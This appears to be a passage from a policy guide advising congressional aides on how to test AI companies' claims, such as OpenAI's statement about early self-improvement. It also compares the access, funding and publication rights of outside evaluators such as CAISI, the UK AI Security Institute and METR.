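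An office can use the sample size to judge how easily luck could explain a result. If AI made no difference, and each project were equally likely to finish early or late, at least 7 out of 10 would finish early about 17% of the time. At least 70 out of 100 would do so about once in 25,000 times. But a large sample doesn't help if managers used AI on the projects they already expected to go well. An aide should ask who chose the projects and when they chose them.

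A legislative office can ask a company whether it would make the same request if its finding had been the opposite. The answer shows whether the finding matters to the request. If OpenAI would have written the same sentence whatever its staff had measured, the sentence provides no evidence and should not change anyone's mind. OpenAI might reasonably answer that it would want a stronger CAISI either way. That would help the office, which could then judge the CAISI request without deciding whether to believe the finding.

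Companies can easily give a flattering answer to a hypothetical question about the past. An aide can instead ask what measurement on the next model would lead OpenAI to withdraw the statement, write down the answer, and request that measurement after the release.

The request for contrary findings should include anything the company has said elsewhere that seems to conflict with its claim. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reportedly said that a new model could not work independently for long periods. Four months later, it cited early signs of self-improvement. Both statements may be correct, since a model can help researchers a great deal without working alone, and OpenAI may have built better models since February. But an office should ask which explanation applies, because OpenAI described its models as limited when the question was whether to add safeguards and as powerful when it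 was asking for policies.

Written questions leave a record and make it harder for a lobbyist to answer an easier question than the one the aide asked. The office should keep the reply, since a written answer to a specific request may never appear in a lobbying report. If OpenAI says some figures are too sensitive to put in writing, the office can still ask for a written list of what the company is withholding and why, then hear the figures in private.

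The office should ask a rival for its own results, not its opinion of OpenAI. Anthropic knows how fast its own research is moving, but it has given similar warnings and also wants CAISI to do more testing, so its agreement would be weaker evidence than its figures. Meta or Google might have more reason to look for weaknesses in the claim. Any of them could measure its own speed-up using OpenAI's definition. If the results differed widely, either the companies really differ or nobody yet knows how to measure the speed-up.

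Few offices have time to take all six steps for every claim. The steps are worth the effort when a vote depends on the finding being true. For a less important claim, an aide can ask only for the number and the comparison. The Congressional Research Service also answers confidential questions from any member's office, but it cannot make a company hand over its data.

### Who can check the answer

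An outside evaluator can only check what it has access to. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute mostly test models. They could measure how well an OpenAI model carries out research tasks, but not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. Measuring that requires the company's records of projects, staff and computing power, which an evaluator working inside the company may be able to see.

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

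| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unreleased models, if developers agree; any model with public weights | US government | The government decides; it published its DeepSeek results |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, if developers agree; released models | British government | Publishes evaluations, including those of Mythos, but can withhold sensitive details |
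| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of employees | Mainly donations; no payment from Anthropic for its recent study | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Varies, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Varies; an office should ask each of them | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

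The government bodies depend on developers for early access to models, though not for money. They also answer to politicians. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary used CAISI's DeepSeek results to promote American AI, and department officials later ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. The UK institute is further from American politics, but Congress cannot compel it to testify.

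Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks is too generous. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot end their visit, whereas METR works under an agreement with the company it is examining. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's extensive redactions to METR's November report were "narrow" without seeing what they covered. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

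OpenAI has four assessors, so one may notice what another missed, but only where their scopes overlap. Their interests differ too. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Goodfire is a start-up that Anthropic has invested in. That investment gives Goodfire less reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI could use it to dismiss Goodfire's criticism.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the best current practice in January 2026, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work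 if audits became common, but saying that evaluators like themselves cannot yet offer full assurance does little to promote their services.

The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. It warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems. When a company cites an outside review, an aide should therefore ask which version of the model the evaluators examined and on what dates. She should also ask the evaluators directly who chose the questions, what they requested but did not receive, and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing.

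A company that lets outside evaluators publish a report doesn't necessarily let them tell Congress about the evidence behind it. A committee can ask the company to let the evaluators brief a few staff members in private on the material it redacted. The company could reasonably insist that staff not take copies, especially if the material would help competitors. Refusing altogether would be harder to justify, because the company has already shown the material to outsiders.

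METR is best placed to check OpenAI's statement about self-improvement because it has already estimated the speed-up at Anthropic and now has an agreement with OpenAI. An office should ask METR and OpenAI whether that agreement covers the speed of OpenAI's research and, if it doesn't, ask OpenAI to extend it. METR's findings at Anthropic make OpenAI's statement more plausible, but they concern another company and include data from after June. Until OpenAI or an evaluator produces a figure, the statement is a good reason for Congress to fund measurement, but not to adopt any policy that depends on the speed-up already being large.
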